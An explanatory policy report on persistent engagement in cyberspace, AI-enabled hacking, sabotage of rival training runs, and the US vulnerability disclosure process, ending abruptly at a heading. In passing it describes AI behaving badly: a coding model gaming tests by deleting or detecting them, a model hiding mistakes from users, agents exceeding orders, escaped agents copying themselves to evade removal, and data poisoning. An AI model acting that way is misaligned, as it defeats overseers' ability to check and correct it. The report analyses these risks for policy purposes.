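Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar and former White House cyber official, has asked since the doctrine's early days how it affects US rivals, and he frames the question in terms of feedback. A thermostat produces negative feedback by turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. Persistent engagement is supposed to work the same way, with American disruption making attacks harder until rivals attack less. With positive feedback, rivals would instead see the disruption as an unprovoked attack and respond with more attacks of their own.

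Healey and Snyder expect positive feedback, partly because rivals don't agree on what counts as a provocation. US intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election in part because he blamed the United States for the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. He thought he was retaliating, while Americans thought he had started it. The United States can also send contradictory signals. The military might accept an act of ordinary espionage, but the Justice Department might then indict the spies.

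The risk of escalation depends largely on what the rivals want. If neither side seeks dominance, each can decide on its own that escalation isn't worth it. If both do, losing has serious consequences, and they are likely to take larger risks before giving in. Healey and Snyder think American leaders increasingly want dominance.

Supporters reply that the escalation critics feared has not happened. Chatham House, a British think tank, found no evidence that the doctrine had caused significant instability, though it reported that critics consider the approach very risky. Healey and Snyder answer that great powers have avoided direct war of every kind in recent decades, so persistent engagement may deserve little credit for the lack of escalation. They also see no obvious fall in the number or severity of state attacks after eight years.

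The record is evidence against the strongest warnings of 2018, but it does not show that persistent engagement works, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without it. In 2018, Healey asked for a timetable and for criteria for judging success and failure. Without them, supporters can treat each new attack as a reason for more engagement.

Even the evidence on diplomacy is disputed. Healey and Snyder credit political pressure from the Obama administration with a steep drop in Chinese commercial espionage. Fischerkeller and Harknett consider the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi Jinping a failure because the spying continued. Both could be right if the spying fell and later rose again.

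Ben Buchanan's objection is that even defensive intrusions can make a rival feel threatened. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies to hacking the idea of a security dilemma from international relations, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. A state may break into a rival's network only to learn what attacks the rival is preparing. But the rival cannot easily tell spying from preparation for sabotage, so it has good reason to assume the worst and seek similar access. Defending forward requires this kind of intrusion.

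Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory suggests that where intrusions are routine, finding another one is no cause for panic. This seems convincing for spying on a ministry, but less so for a case like Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that maintained access to energy, transport, water and communications systems. *Red Kraken*, an account of a war game by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes the assessment that this access was preparation for disruption in a crisis. In the game's first move, a similar attack disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, which could matter a good deal to an army trying to ship supplies.

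### What AI does to friction and signals

In *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects* (2020), Christopher Whyte gave an early account of how AI would affect the doctrine of persistent engagement. He was concerned that AI would make attackers' behavior harder to influence and interpret, though he did not claim that it favors attackers overall.

How much friction an operation causes depends on how hard it is for the rival to recover. Suppose US forces dismantle the servers a rival uses for its intrusions. This sets the rival back if skilled staff need a month to replace them, but if an AI system can do most of the work in an afternoon, the operation has achieved little and may have revealed how the Americans got in. Whyte expected AI to make rebuilding easier, and so to make failed friction more common. He worried that both sides might then escalate in search of more damaging operations.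 A rival might even welcome some of the fighting as a chance to train its own defensive systems, or to train the American ones to expect the wrong behavior.

AI systems also create new targets. An attacker can poison a system by tampering with the data it learns from, for instance so that it ignores a certain kind of intrusion. According to Whyte, persistent engagement treats espionage as acceptable. But poisoning may begin with the same quiet access to a network and leave even fewer signs of hostility. To keep tolerating espionage while forbidding poisoning, governments would have to tell the two apart, and under the doctrine they communicate such limits only through their operations.

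Whyte wrote before AI agents could run operations, and much of his article concerns malicious software that would choose its own targets and methods. His point about cost has since become more important. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have seldom had strategic effects mainly because experts are scarce, and that AI will ease the shortage. Russia faced this constraint when it invaded Ukraine. Its operations became much cruder within weeks as the attackers used up their prepared tools, according to research by Jon Bateman described in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

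### Agents and private companies

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) commits the US government to adopting agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". It also calls for defeating adversaries before they breach American networks, which is the logic of defending forward. But it combines this with deterrence, promising to impose consequences on attackers, and not only in cyberspace. That promise partly addresses Miller and Pollard's complaint about answering hacks only with hacks.

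In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code software against about 30 targets, automating 80 to 90 percent of the work. Just Security describes a further stage, in which AI agents could independently run campaigns that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. A state with such agents could target an entire industry at once. Contact between states would then be much closer to constant, because the number of people on shift would no longer limit it.

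After a war game set in 2027, army officials told Breaking Defense that they might allow their own defensive agents more autonomy in wartime than in peacetime. This is reasonable because a slow defense may fail during a large attack. But people would then supervise the agents less when a misunderstanding between states was most dangerous.

In August 2026 President Trump opened offensive cyber operations to private companies. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) created a program in which vetted American firms can spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems. The companies act for the government and not on their own authority, although SecureWorld's *Trump Memo Lets Private Firms Hack Back at Cybercriminals* (2026) described this as hacking back. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department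 of Homeland Security, oversee the program and must review every operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure people or amount to a use of force under international law. A company that discovers it has entered an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it.

The program targets criminals, so it isn't persistent engagement between states, but the two can be hard to separate. Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Many states use criminals as proxies or tolerate them. A company that meant to disrupt a criminal gang could therefore hit a group that a foreign intelligence service regarded as its own.

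Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* adds that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. The article proposes that officials test and certify any agents the companies use, and that operators monitor them in real time and keep the ability to shut them down. Written approval for each operation is a strong safeguard when people carry out what the directors approved, but it is weaker if an agent makes thousands of choices afterward.

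### Disrupting a rival's training run

A state might already have access to the network of a rival's data center when it learns that the rival has begun a 100-day training run there for a powerful new AI model. Under persistent engagement, the state would favor acting early and repeatedly to keep the rival from building up an advantage.

An attacker could crash the computers a rival is using to train a model. Developers guard against ordinary failures by saving copies of a model as it trains. If the rival saves a copy every day, a crash might destroy a day's work and take another four days to repair. Delaying the run by two months would then take 12 successful attacks. The rival's engineers would look for the cause after each one, and they might well find the intruder before the twelfth.

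Poisoning the training data might do more damage and be harder to detect. But if it worked, the rival could finish the run without noticing and deploy a model with dangerous tendencies its developers had not intended, so sabotage meant to weaken the rival could make its AI harder to control. Attacking the power supply would avoid this problem and might stop the run for longer, but it could also cut power to a hospital, and the rival might treat it as an armed attack.

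A single operation will seldom serve both friction and bargaining well. If a state disguises a crash as an ordinary fault, it delays the rival's training run without revealing its access, but the rival learns nothing about what the state will tolerate. If the state makes its responsibility clear, it sends that message but probably loses its access.

The security dilemma would be acute here. An engineer who finds foreign code in the data center may not know whether the intruder wants to study the model, steal its weights or ruin it. The targeted state might respond by moving the project to an isolated site and speeding it up, with less time for safety testing. A state that broke in because it feared the project was reckless could therefore make the danger worse.

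An article in War on the Rocks argues that what states do in cyberspace is more like a fait accompli (a gain taken before the other side can prevent it) than a threat. Stealing the weights would fit this description well, but crashing the run fits less well because the rival can start again.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang considered the same kind of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reasoned that the first state to get superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might dominate everyone else, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project before either could happen. Since every state could expect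 this, none should try to get superintelligence first.

MAIM resembles persistent engagement in its methods, which range from spying and covert hacking to attacks on power plants and, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centers. But MAIM is a theory of deterrence, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to keep the dangerous project from starting. Constant sabotage would be a sign that deterrence had failed, whereas a state practicing persistent engagement sabotages its rivals routinely and hopes the effects add up.

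Which approach suits AI better depends partly on how the technology advances. If states gain an advantage gradually over many models, the contest resembles the one Fischerkeller and Harknett describe. But if a single system could give its owner a sudden and decisive lead, states would have no time to accumulate small gains, and a threat to deter that one step makes more sense.

MAIM's threat has to be credible, however, and a state that demonstrates its access to a rival's data center is likely to lose that access, which is the problem Lindsay and Gartzke identified. The version of MAIM that relies on physical strikes may therefore be the most credible, but it is also the most likely to start a war.

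It may also be hard to know when to carry out the threat. Satellites can spot a large data center but not a better training method, and there is no clear line between an ordinary new model and an attempt to build superintelligence. A state could attack a commercial project by acting too early, or act too late because it waited for certainty. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Jones (2025) finds the nuclear analogy provocative but acknowledges arguments that nuclear governance won't transfer to AI, since AI lacks state control and reliable means of verification and is harder to contain.

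Mutual assured destruction worked because each side could retaliate even after suffering a nuclear attack. The threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) may be less certain, since a developer with backups and several data centers might lose only weeks to sabotage. A defender of MAIM could answer that deterrence has never required certainty, and that the prospect of losing an enormous investment might be enough to make a government negotiate. That is plausible for a cautious government, but one that believes it is a few weeks from permanent superiority might accept the risk, and might attack its rivals' data centers first to stop them from interfering.

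### Bargaining without an opponent

The idea of continuous contest explains a good deal about AI rivalry. States can steal model weights, spy on laboratories and use AI in their hacking without starting a war. An analyst looking only for a decisive attack would miss most of this. The idea also explains why states would want access to each other's AI infrastructure well before deciding what to do with it.

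Tacit bargaining carries over less well, because it requires an opponent that has interests and can control its own side's actions. As Just Security points out, decades of hacking between rival states have seldom led to serious escalation, partly because human operators could pause, redirect or abort an operation. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions sends a signal that its government did not choose to send. Suppose an American agent has orders to disrupt a criminal group's servers and spreads to a Chinese military network. Chinese officials would see the United States crossing a line. If they retaliated, it would be for a decision that nobody in Washington had made.

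Agents that have escaped their operators altogether are a harder case. RAND's Day After AGI series, which includes exercises called Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, examines how the US government should respond to crises involving artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency after four runs, in which participants acted as senior national security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such officials could threaten or negotiate with a foreign government they suspected of launching the agents, but neither would stop the attack if no government controlled the agents.

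Friction would still be of some use. The FBI has used a court procedure to remove malicious code that a Chinese group had left on hundreds of company servers, without having to persuade the group to stop. Removing copies of an escaped agent from hacked computers might be similar, though a capable agent could move or copy itself again during the removal. The government responsible for the agent would also need to tell its rivals that the agent's hacking wasn't deliberate. Healey and Snyder note that rivals have few channels for such warnings even now. A government that had spent years hacking a rival would also have trouble convincing it that this time the software had acted on its own.

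## Vulnerability equities and the decision to disclose a flaw

Persistent engagement depends on access to other people's networks, and much of that access comes through zero-days. A government that finds one can tell the software's maker, which can then issue a patch. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy, which leaves everyone who runs the software exposed to anyone else who finds it.

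Deciding whether to disclose a flaw is awkward because governments, hospitals and criminals everywhere run much the same software. A flaw in a popular router might let the NSA read a foreign ministry's email and also let a foreign intelligence service into an American power company's network. A patch would protect the power company, but it would eventually end the NSA's access to the ministry's email.

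The vulnerabilities equities process (VEP) is the US government's procedure for weighing agencies' interests and deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Officials in Washington call these interests "equities".

### From Heartbleed to a public charter

Few people outside government had heard of the process before April 2014, when researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, which much of the web relied on. Many suspected the NSA had known about the flaw and kept quiet, which the agency denied. The National Security Council said the government should disclose flaws unless it had "a clear national security or law enforcement need" for secrecy, according to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014).

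In *Heartbleed* (2014), Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, then listed nine questions he asked when an agency wanted to keep a flaw secret. Some were about exposure, such as how widely American infrastructure used the software and how much harm an enemy could do. Others were about how badly the government needed the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. He also asked whether someone else was likely to find the flaw, whether the government would notice if they used it, whether a patch was possible, and whether an agency could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. He wrote that there were no hard and fast rules, but that the process was biased toward disclosure.

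The policy behind the process dated from 2010 but first became public in 2015. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015) promised quick decisions and full consultation. Daniel wrote that the White House had "re-invigorated" its efforts to implement the policy that spring, which suggests agencies had not been following it very closely.

The next embarrassment came in August 2016, when a group calling itself Shadow Brokers published stolen hacking tools that almost certainly belonged to the NSA. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, counted 15 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Several appeared to use zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that many American companies had bought. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world using a Windows flaw that the NSA had once exploited.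 Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, took the attacks as a reminder that criminals can use the same flaws as spies. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before WannaCry, so the victims suffered from slow patching as well as government secrecy.

In November 2017 the Trump administration published a charter for the Vulnerability Equities Process. Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief whose account of an operation Buchanan used at CSET, was then the White House cybersecurity coordinator. He defended the charter in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent*, where he promised annual reports and denied that the government held "massive stockpiles" of flaws.

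### How the agencies decide

Under the 2017 charter, a decision goes roughly as follows:

1. An agency that obtains a new flaw, one not yet publicly known, submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. The agency describes the flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, normally within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake in the matter have five business days to agree or object. If they object, experts from the agencies concerned try to settle the disagreement.
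4. The Equities Review Board decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year.

The board includes the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Justice Department, but also Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy, State and Commerce. Its members consider the four groups of interests listed by the White House: defense; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and international partnerships. The Commerce Department might argue that foreign customers will stop buying an American company's routers if they learn that Washington knew of a flaw and hid it. The State Department might raise concerns about an ally that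 uses the same routers, or about the UN norm that encourages governments to report vulnerabilities.

The arrangement has weaknesses. The NSA runs the secretariat and is also one of the main users of the flaws. The charter allows exceptions where an agency has promised a foreign partner or a private seller not to share the details, so an agency can avoid the process by buying a flaw under such an agreement. Because individual decisions are secret, outsiders have little way to check whether the process favors disclosure as intended.

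Joyce rejected calls for the government to disclose every flaw, which he said would be "unilateral disarmament". He also thought American disclosures were unlikely to fix the flaws that rivals were using, because the government could see little of what rivals were finding. Data can help show how often two parties find the same flaw.

### The arithmetic of rediscovery

Suppose rivals have a constant probability *r* per year of rediscovering a given flaw. The chance that no rival has found it after *T* years is then (1 − *r*)^*T*. Over five years, that chance is about 75 percent if *r* is 5.7 percent and about 33 percent if *r* is 20 percent.

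Rivals are much more likely to find at least one flaw in a government's collection than to find any particular one. If they have a 5.7 percent chance of finding each flaw within a year, and the discoveries are independent, they have about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one in a collection of 20. If the chance for each flaw is 20 percent, they are nearly certain to find at least one.

The same *r* gives a rough rule for the annual review. If keeping a flaw for another year is worth *V* in intelligence, and a rival who found it would do harm *H*, the board should keep the flaw only if *V* is greater than *r* × *H*. This means *H* can be up to about 17 times *V* if *r* is 5.7 percent, but only five times *V* if *r* is 20 percent. Nobody can put exact numbers on *V* and *H*, but the rule explains why officials who agree about a flaw's value might still disagree about keeping it.

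The Shadow Brokers leak showed that this reasoning was incomplete, because a rival can also steal the flaw. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year, the chance that a government is still the only one to know of a flaw after five years is 75 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance each year of a theft or leak, that falls to about 58 percent. A government can reduce the risk of theft by guarding its tools better, but it has no such control over rediscovery.

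### Why two studies found different rates

The 5.7 percent figure comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private source they called BUSBY. Over half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown. They checked how many of the others had become public because somebody else had found and disclosed them.

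The share of flaws that others had also found depended on how often the owner of the collection removed those that had become public. The median share was 0.87 percent when the owner removed them every 90 days and 5.76 percent when the owner did so yearly. Over the whole 14 years, it was 40 percent.

Other results from the same data suggest that a constant yearly rate is a crude assumption. A quarter of the exploits survived for no more than about a year and a half, whereas at a steady 5.7 percent a year only about 8 percent of all the exploits would have died by then. Yet the average life was 6.9 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. The researchers noted that exploits that died tended to die early. They also found no characteristic that reliably marked a flaw as likely to last, which makes it harder for a board to decide which flaws are safe to keep.

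Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. They counted the serious flaws that more than one person or organization had reported to the software maker before the patch came out. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 met this test, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Google's Android phone software. It was only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, but OpenSSL's records were poor. For example, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had been in the code for years, and the records credited only one of them.

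The paper's July 2017 version had higher rediscovery rates for both browsers. Its abstract also estimated that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. Some of the supposed duplicates in Chrome came from Google's own automated testing, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The October revision corrected the counts and dropped the estimate about intelligence agencies, but the researchers thought their main conclusion still held. Herr had told CyberScoop that with a rate this high, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more closely.

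The two studies' results differ mostly because they studied different people. The people who report bugs to Google often use similar tools on the same software, so they tend to find the same bugs. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws they could turn into working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that they searched in different places with different methods. The studies also covered different time periods. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a patch appeared, and more than 60 percent of the duplicates in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Their 12.7 percent is therefore a poor choice for *r* in the formula, since compounding it over several years assumes that this early concentration of duplicates would recur every year.

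Neither study measured how often foreign intelligence services find a flaw and keep it secret, which is what the Equities Review Board most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this problem with the RAND study. The error could go in either direction, because some public disclosures may come from harmless people and some dangerous rediscoveries may never become public. The Shadow Brokers leak provides rare evidence of the NSA's own experience. Other people had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak (20 percent), but that sample is too small to base policy on.

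Even a reliably low rate of rediscovery would leave room for argument about disclosure. Ablon and Bogart point out that two parties may seldom find the same flaw because software contains so many, in which case disclosing one protects people very little, since an attacker will just find another. The rate may also be low because the flaws are so hard to find that rivals are unlikely to discover them. Both explanations favor keeping flaws secret. The counterargument is that even a small chance of disaster can be too much, especially for software that runs hospitals.

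### What Mythos changed

All of this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small group of organizations through a partnership called Project Glasswing. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon 2026) lists Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation among the partners. The aim was for organizations whose software many others depend on to find and fix their own flaws before attackers got equally capable models. Ee and colleagues had proposed nearly the same approach in 2025. Ee also moved between the two fields, having coordinated cyber policy for Singapore's government and worked at the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative.

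Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Only three warranted their own entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, so the total probably overstates how many would have been useful to an attacker. It is still remarkable for software that professionals had been searching for years. By comparison, Herr and colleagues found 472 serious vulnerabilities in their Firefox records from 2012 to 2016.

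AI had been getting better at finding flaws for some time. Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink* notes that in June 2025 the automated system XBOW reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a site where people earn money by reporting flaws. That August, the systems in the government's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code in four hours.

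These tools matter to the VEP mainly because of their effect on *r*. Human researchers have their own habits and favorite methods, which helps explain the low overlap RAND found. If American and Chinese agencies point similar models at the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives some evidence of this from curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. Stenberg, who maintains curl, now receives duplicate reports because more than one person has run the same AI tools on its code. One maintainer's experience doesn't establish a rate. But if *r* rose to 50 percent, a flaw would have only a 3 percent chance of remaining exclusive for five years, and a government would do better to use it quickly and disclose it than to save it for a crisis.

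An agency may also lose less by disclosing a flaw than it once did. With a good model, it can look for a replacement instead of waiting months for a specialist to find one. This is another reason to disclose, at least while there are more flaws to find.

### The backlog of unpatched flaws

Disclosure helps only if somebody fixes the flaw and users install the patch. Stenberg stopped paying rewards for bug reports in early 2026 because so many were AI-generated nonsense, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. Later reports were much better, and so took more work to assess. Each takes hours or days, and few include a fix, although the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the problem. Many describe ordinary bugs with no effect on security.

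Ee and Kraprayoon describe the remaining delays. Developers have to test a patch to make sure it doesn't break something else, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024 when it disrupted airports. Administrators then have to test it again on their own systems without interrupting service. In August, Miller (2026) reported in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were already finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

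Public record-keeping has fallen behind too. Submissions to the main US vulnerability database rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to the trade publication Forkast, and in April 2026 its managers put older entries into a "Not Scheduled" category. The backlog of unanalyzed entries makes it harder for a hospital with two IT staff to know which patches to install first, though it doesn't measure how many flaws remain unpatched. After the government asked for advice on modernizing the database, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the cataloging system.

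Attackers can also learn from a disclosure. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports a case in which an attacker had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public. In RAND's older data, the median time from finding a flaw to finishing an exploit was 22 days. The comparison is loose because the nine-hour figure comes from a single striking case, but it suggests that users now have much less time to install a patch. Experts told Axios that AI would eventually favor defenders, but only after two or three years.

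This gives officials who want to keep flaws secret a better argument than before. If a software maker has hundreds of reports waiting, one more from the government may sit in the queue for months while more people learn about it. The argument works best for obscure flaws in badly maintained software. For a serious flaw in a widely used product, the maker has strong reason to handle the report first, and the higher risk of rediscovery matters more.

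### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

An executive order of June 2026 gave the government 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds. *When AI Finds a Software Flaw* (Schlangen, 2026) describes the result, Gold Eagle, which began work in July under the Treasury's leadership. Its job is to stop organizations from duplicating each other's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and coordinate the patches. Its partners include the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

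*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts considered the government's promises for the clearinghouse overblown but thought it could help organizations decide which flaws to patch first. That would be useful because the shortage is now in the capacity to fix flaws rather than to find them.

Schlangen is more concerned about who can delay telling the software's maker about a flaw, which neither the order nor a later CISA fact sheet specifies. Suppose a company reports a flaw in a common network device to Gold Eagle, and an independent researcher reports the same flaw to CISA by the older route later that day. CISA would normally pass the researcher's report to the maker. It is unclear whether the NSA, a Gold Eagle partner, could hold back the company's report to use the flaw first, or whether it would have to go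 through the VEP.

The worry is reasonable because companies report flaws to get them fixed, and a clearinghouse could pass those reports to American hacking operations. If companies suspected this was happening, they would have good reason to stop reporting flaws, and foreign companies would stop first.

### Proposals for a faster process

Schlangen wants Congress to require Gold Eagle to record where each confirmed flaw came from and, by default, to notify the maker immediately. An agency that wanted a delay would have to refer the flaw to the VEP. This would close the loophole with few drawbacks, but it would send more cases to a board whose procedure allows days for each one and which could struggle with the volume. If its members spent half an hour on each of the 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox, they would need more than three working weeks.

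Twelve years after publishing his nine questions, Daniel has joined Jason Healey in calling for an overhaul of how the United States keeps flaws for offensive operations. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the large number of flaws AI will discover makes this necessary. They also recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers, so the dispute was not simply between spies and defenders.

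In 2014 Daniel asked how likely it was that someone else would discover a vulnerability. RAND's data suggested that this was fairly unlikely, but AI makes it more likely. His question about using a flaw for a short period before disclosing it also looks more important now, because a short period may be all that an agency gets. An annual review makes little sense if rivals might find most of an agency's undisclosed flaws within a year. One obvious remedy would be for each decision to withhold a flaw to expire automatically after a few weeks or months, with disclosure to follow unless the board votes again to keep it secret. The board could then spend its time on the few flaws that an agency badly wanted to keep.

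Melissa Hathaway, who led cyber policy reviews for Presidents Bush and Obama, emphasizes repair. In the abstract of her June article, which Schneier (2026) published in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, she blames software makers' decades-long practice of shipping products quickly and fixing them later. She wants governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams to coordinate patching on a large scale, and calls for sustained investment in tools that repair flaws automatically. She also discusses unsupported older systems, which may have nobody left to write patches for them.

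Some of Schneier's readers were unconvinced. One noted that Hathaway gives defenders 12 to 24 months without explaining where the figure comes from. Another argued that AI is mostly finding neglected flaws of familiar kinds, so few will turn up after a large initial cleanup. If that is right, heavy spending on repair now would bring benefits for years. But companies are quickly writing new code with AI, and if that code brings new flaws just as quickly, the cleanup will never end. Hathaway's emphasis on automatic repair seems right in either case, since a better disclosure process can't help a software maker that has no time to read the reports it receives.

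### A company deciding who gets a dangerous model

Anthropic's decision about Mythos resembles a private version of the VEP. Mythos was useful to both attackers and defenders, so the company had to decide who should get it and when, and it chose a small group. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast this with OpenAI, which gave a wider range of defenders graduated access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model.

Any such decision has only a temporary effect. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by about eight months. Restricting a model therefore delays attackers without stopping them, and the delay helps only if defenders use it. Many hospitals, water utilities and ports can't, because they lack the staff to run a new tool safely. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose which of these organizations to help first, pay for tools that suit them, and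 send engineers to install the tools. One US program is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

The Equities Review Board gives Commerce and State a vote on what the NSA wants to do. A company deciding on its own may hear from its security researchers, lawyers and sales staff, but none of them represents a water utility in Ohio or a bank in Kenya. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American firms. Restricting access to a model also makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's claims about it, and the company might benefit from the publicity of having built something too dangerous to sell.

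The analogy goes wrong over the effects of secrecy. The public remains exposed to a flaw that the NSA keeps secret, whereas nobody is exposed to a model that Anthropic keeps to itself, although defenders lose a tool they could have used. Telling a software maker about a flaw leads to a patch that ruins the attacker's tool, while releasing a model gives the tool to more people. A presumption in favor of disclosure therefore makes sense for software flaws but would be reckless for models. Sharing a model first with the people who can fix the flaws it finds is closer to telling the software's maker, and this is roughly what Glasswing did.

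A private equities process could still borrow some of the VEP's procedure. A company could write down its reasons for restricting a model, give an outsider a vote, and set a date to reconsider the decision. It can reverse only a decision to restrict, however, because it can't recall weights it has published.

### Model defects as vulnerabilities

The other possible extension is to treat a defect in an AI model as a vulnerability that someone could report and the developer could fix. This works fairly well for some defects. Suppose a government tester finds a prompt that makes a popular AI assistant reveal its users' private files. The developer doesn't know about it, other people could discover it, and an intelligence agency might like to use it on a foreign official who relies on the assistant. The tester faces almost exactly the choice the VEP was designed for, and officials should decide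 in advance whether the process covers it.

The NSA could soon have to decide many times whether to disclose a flaw in an AI model. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models. It would be looking for weaknesses in systems it might also want to exploit.

The comparison becomes strained when it comes to fixing the flaw. Herr and colleagues describe a program that should fetch a picture but doesn't check the file type, so an attacker can make it fetch and run a harmful program instead. Once an engineer adds the missing check, anyone can repeat the attack to confirm that it fails, and the program still fetches pictures.

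A software flaw caused by a missing check can be fixed by adding the check, but Mythos's ability to find flaws has no equivalent fix, because defenders need the same skill. A developer can train the model to refuse suspicious requests or limit who may use it, but these measures only restrict access, so anyone who gets around them can use the full ability.

A learned goal is even harder to correct. A coding model might learn in training to make its tests pass, whether or not the program works. If the developer catches it deleting a failing test and trains it to stop, the model may leave the tests alone but write code that recognizes them and returns the expected answers. In that case, the training has corrected one behavior but not the goal that produced it. Repeating the original check would prove little, because the model would pass it.

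The rediscovery calculation also fits poorly here. It applies to one flaw in one product, whose maker can fix it for every user. Companies that train their models in similar ways may end up with models that have similar goals, even if none copied another's mistake. Telling one company would help, but it would not produce a patch that the others could install, and that company might not have a fix either.

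### Conflicting interests inside one institution

The most useful lesson of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for AI may be how it handles an agency's conflicting duties. The NSA is supposed to break into foreign networks and also to help protect American ones, and good intentions don't remove that conflict. The process makes people with different duties argue over whether to disclose a flaw, and it gives those outside the NSA a vote.

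AI companies have a similar conflict. Suppose that two weeks before a release, a safety team finds that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from users. The sales team has promised the model to customers, and a competitor is about to release its own. If the head of the company hears both sides informally and decides that afternoon, there may be no record of the safety team's objection. A written submission, a vote that includes someone with no stake in the sale, and a fixed date for review would at least make the objection harder to forget.

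A company that copied the VEP could easily copy its faults too. An interested party runs the VEP's secretariat, its exceptions suit the people it is supposed to restrain, and the public sees few of its results. The company might also be voting on a defect that nobody knows how to remove, in which case it might have to choose between releasing the model with the defect and not releasing it at all.

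## Norms of responsible state behavior

The UN's eleven norms of responsible state behavior are voluntary, non-binding rules on what states should and should not do with information technology. One covers reporting vulnerabilities, and the State Department can point to it when US agencies argue over whether to disclose a software flaw.

### Norms, treaties and international law

Norms give governments a common standard for judging one another's conduct and intentions, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Breaking a norm has no legal consequences of its own, whereas a state that breaks a treaty it has joined may owe the other members reparations.

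International law applies to hacking with or without the norms. The UN Charter restricts the use of force whether a state uses missiles or malicious code, and states must not intervene in each other's internal affairs. In a 2021 report, available from the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN working group open to every member state agreed that norms add more specific guidance without replacing or altering these obligations. Norms also leave states free to do anything that international law allows. The UN's disarmament research institute finds that UN debates still mix voluntary norms with binding rules (UNIDIR, 2026).

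Governments have practical reasons to prefer norms to treaties. Inspectors can't count zero-days the way they count missiles, so a treaty on hacking would be hard to verify, and legislatures might refuse to ratify it. But a government can accept a norm without changing its behavior.

### What the states agreed

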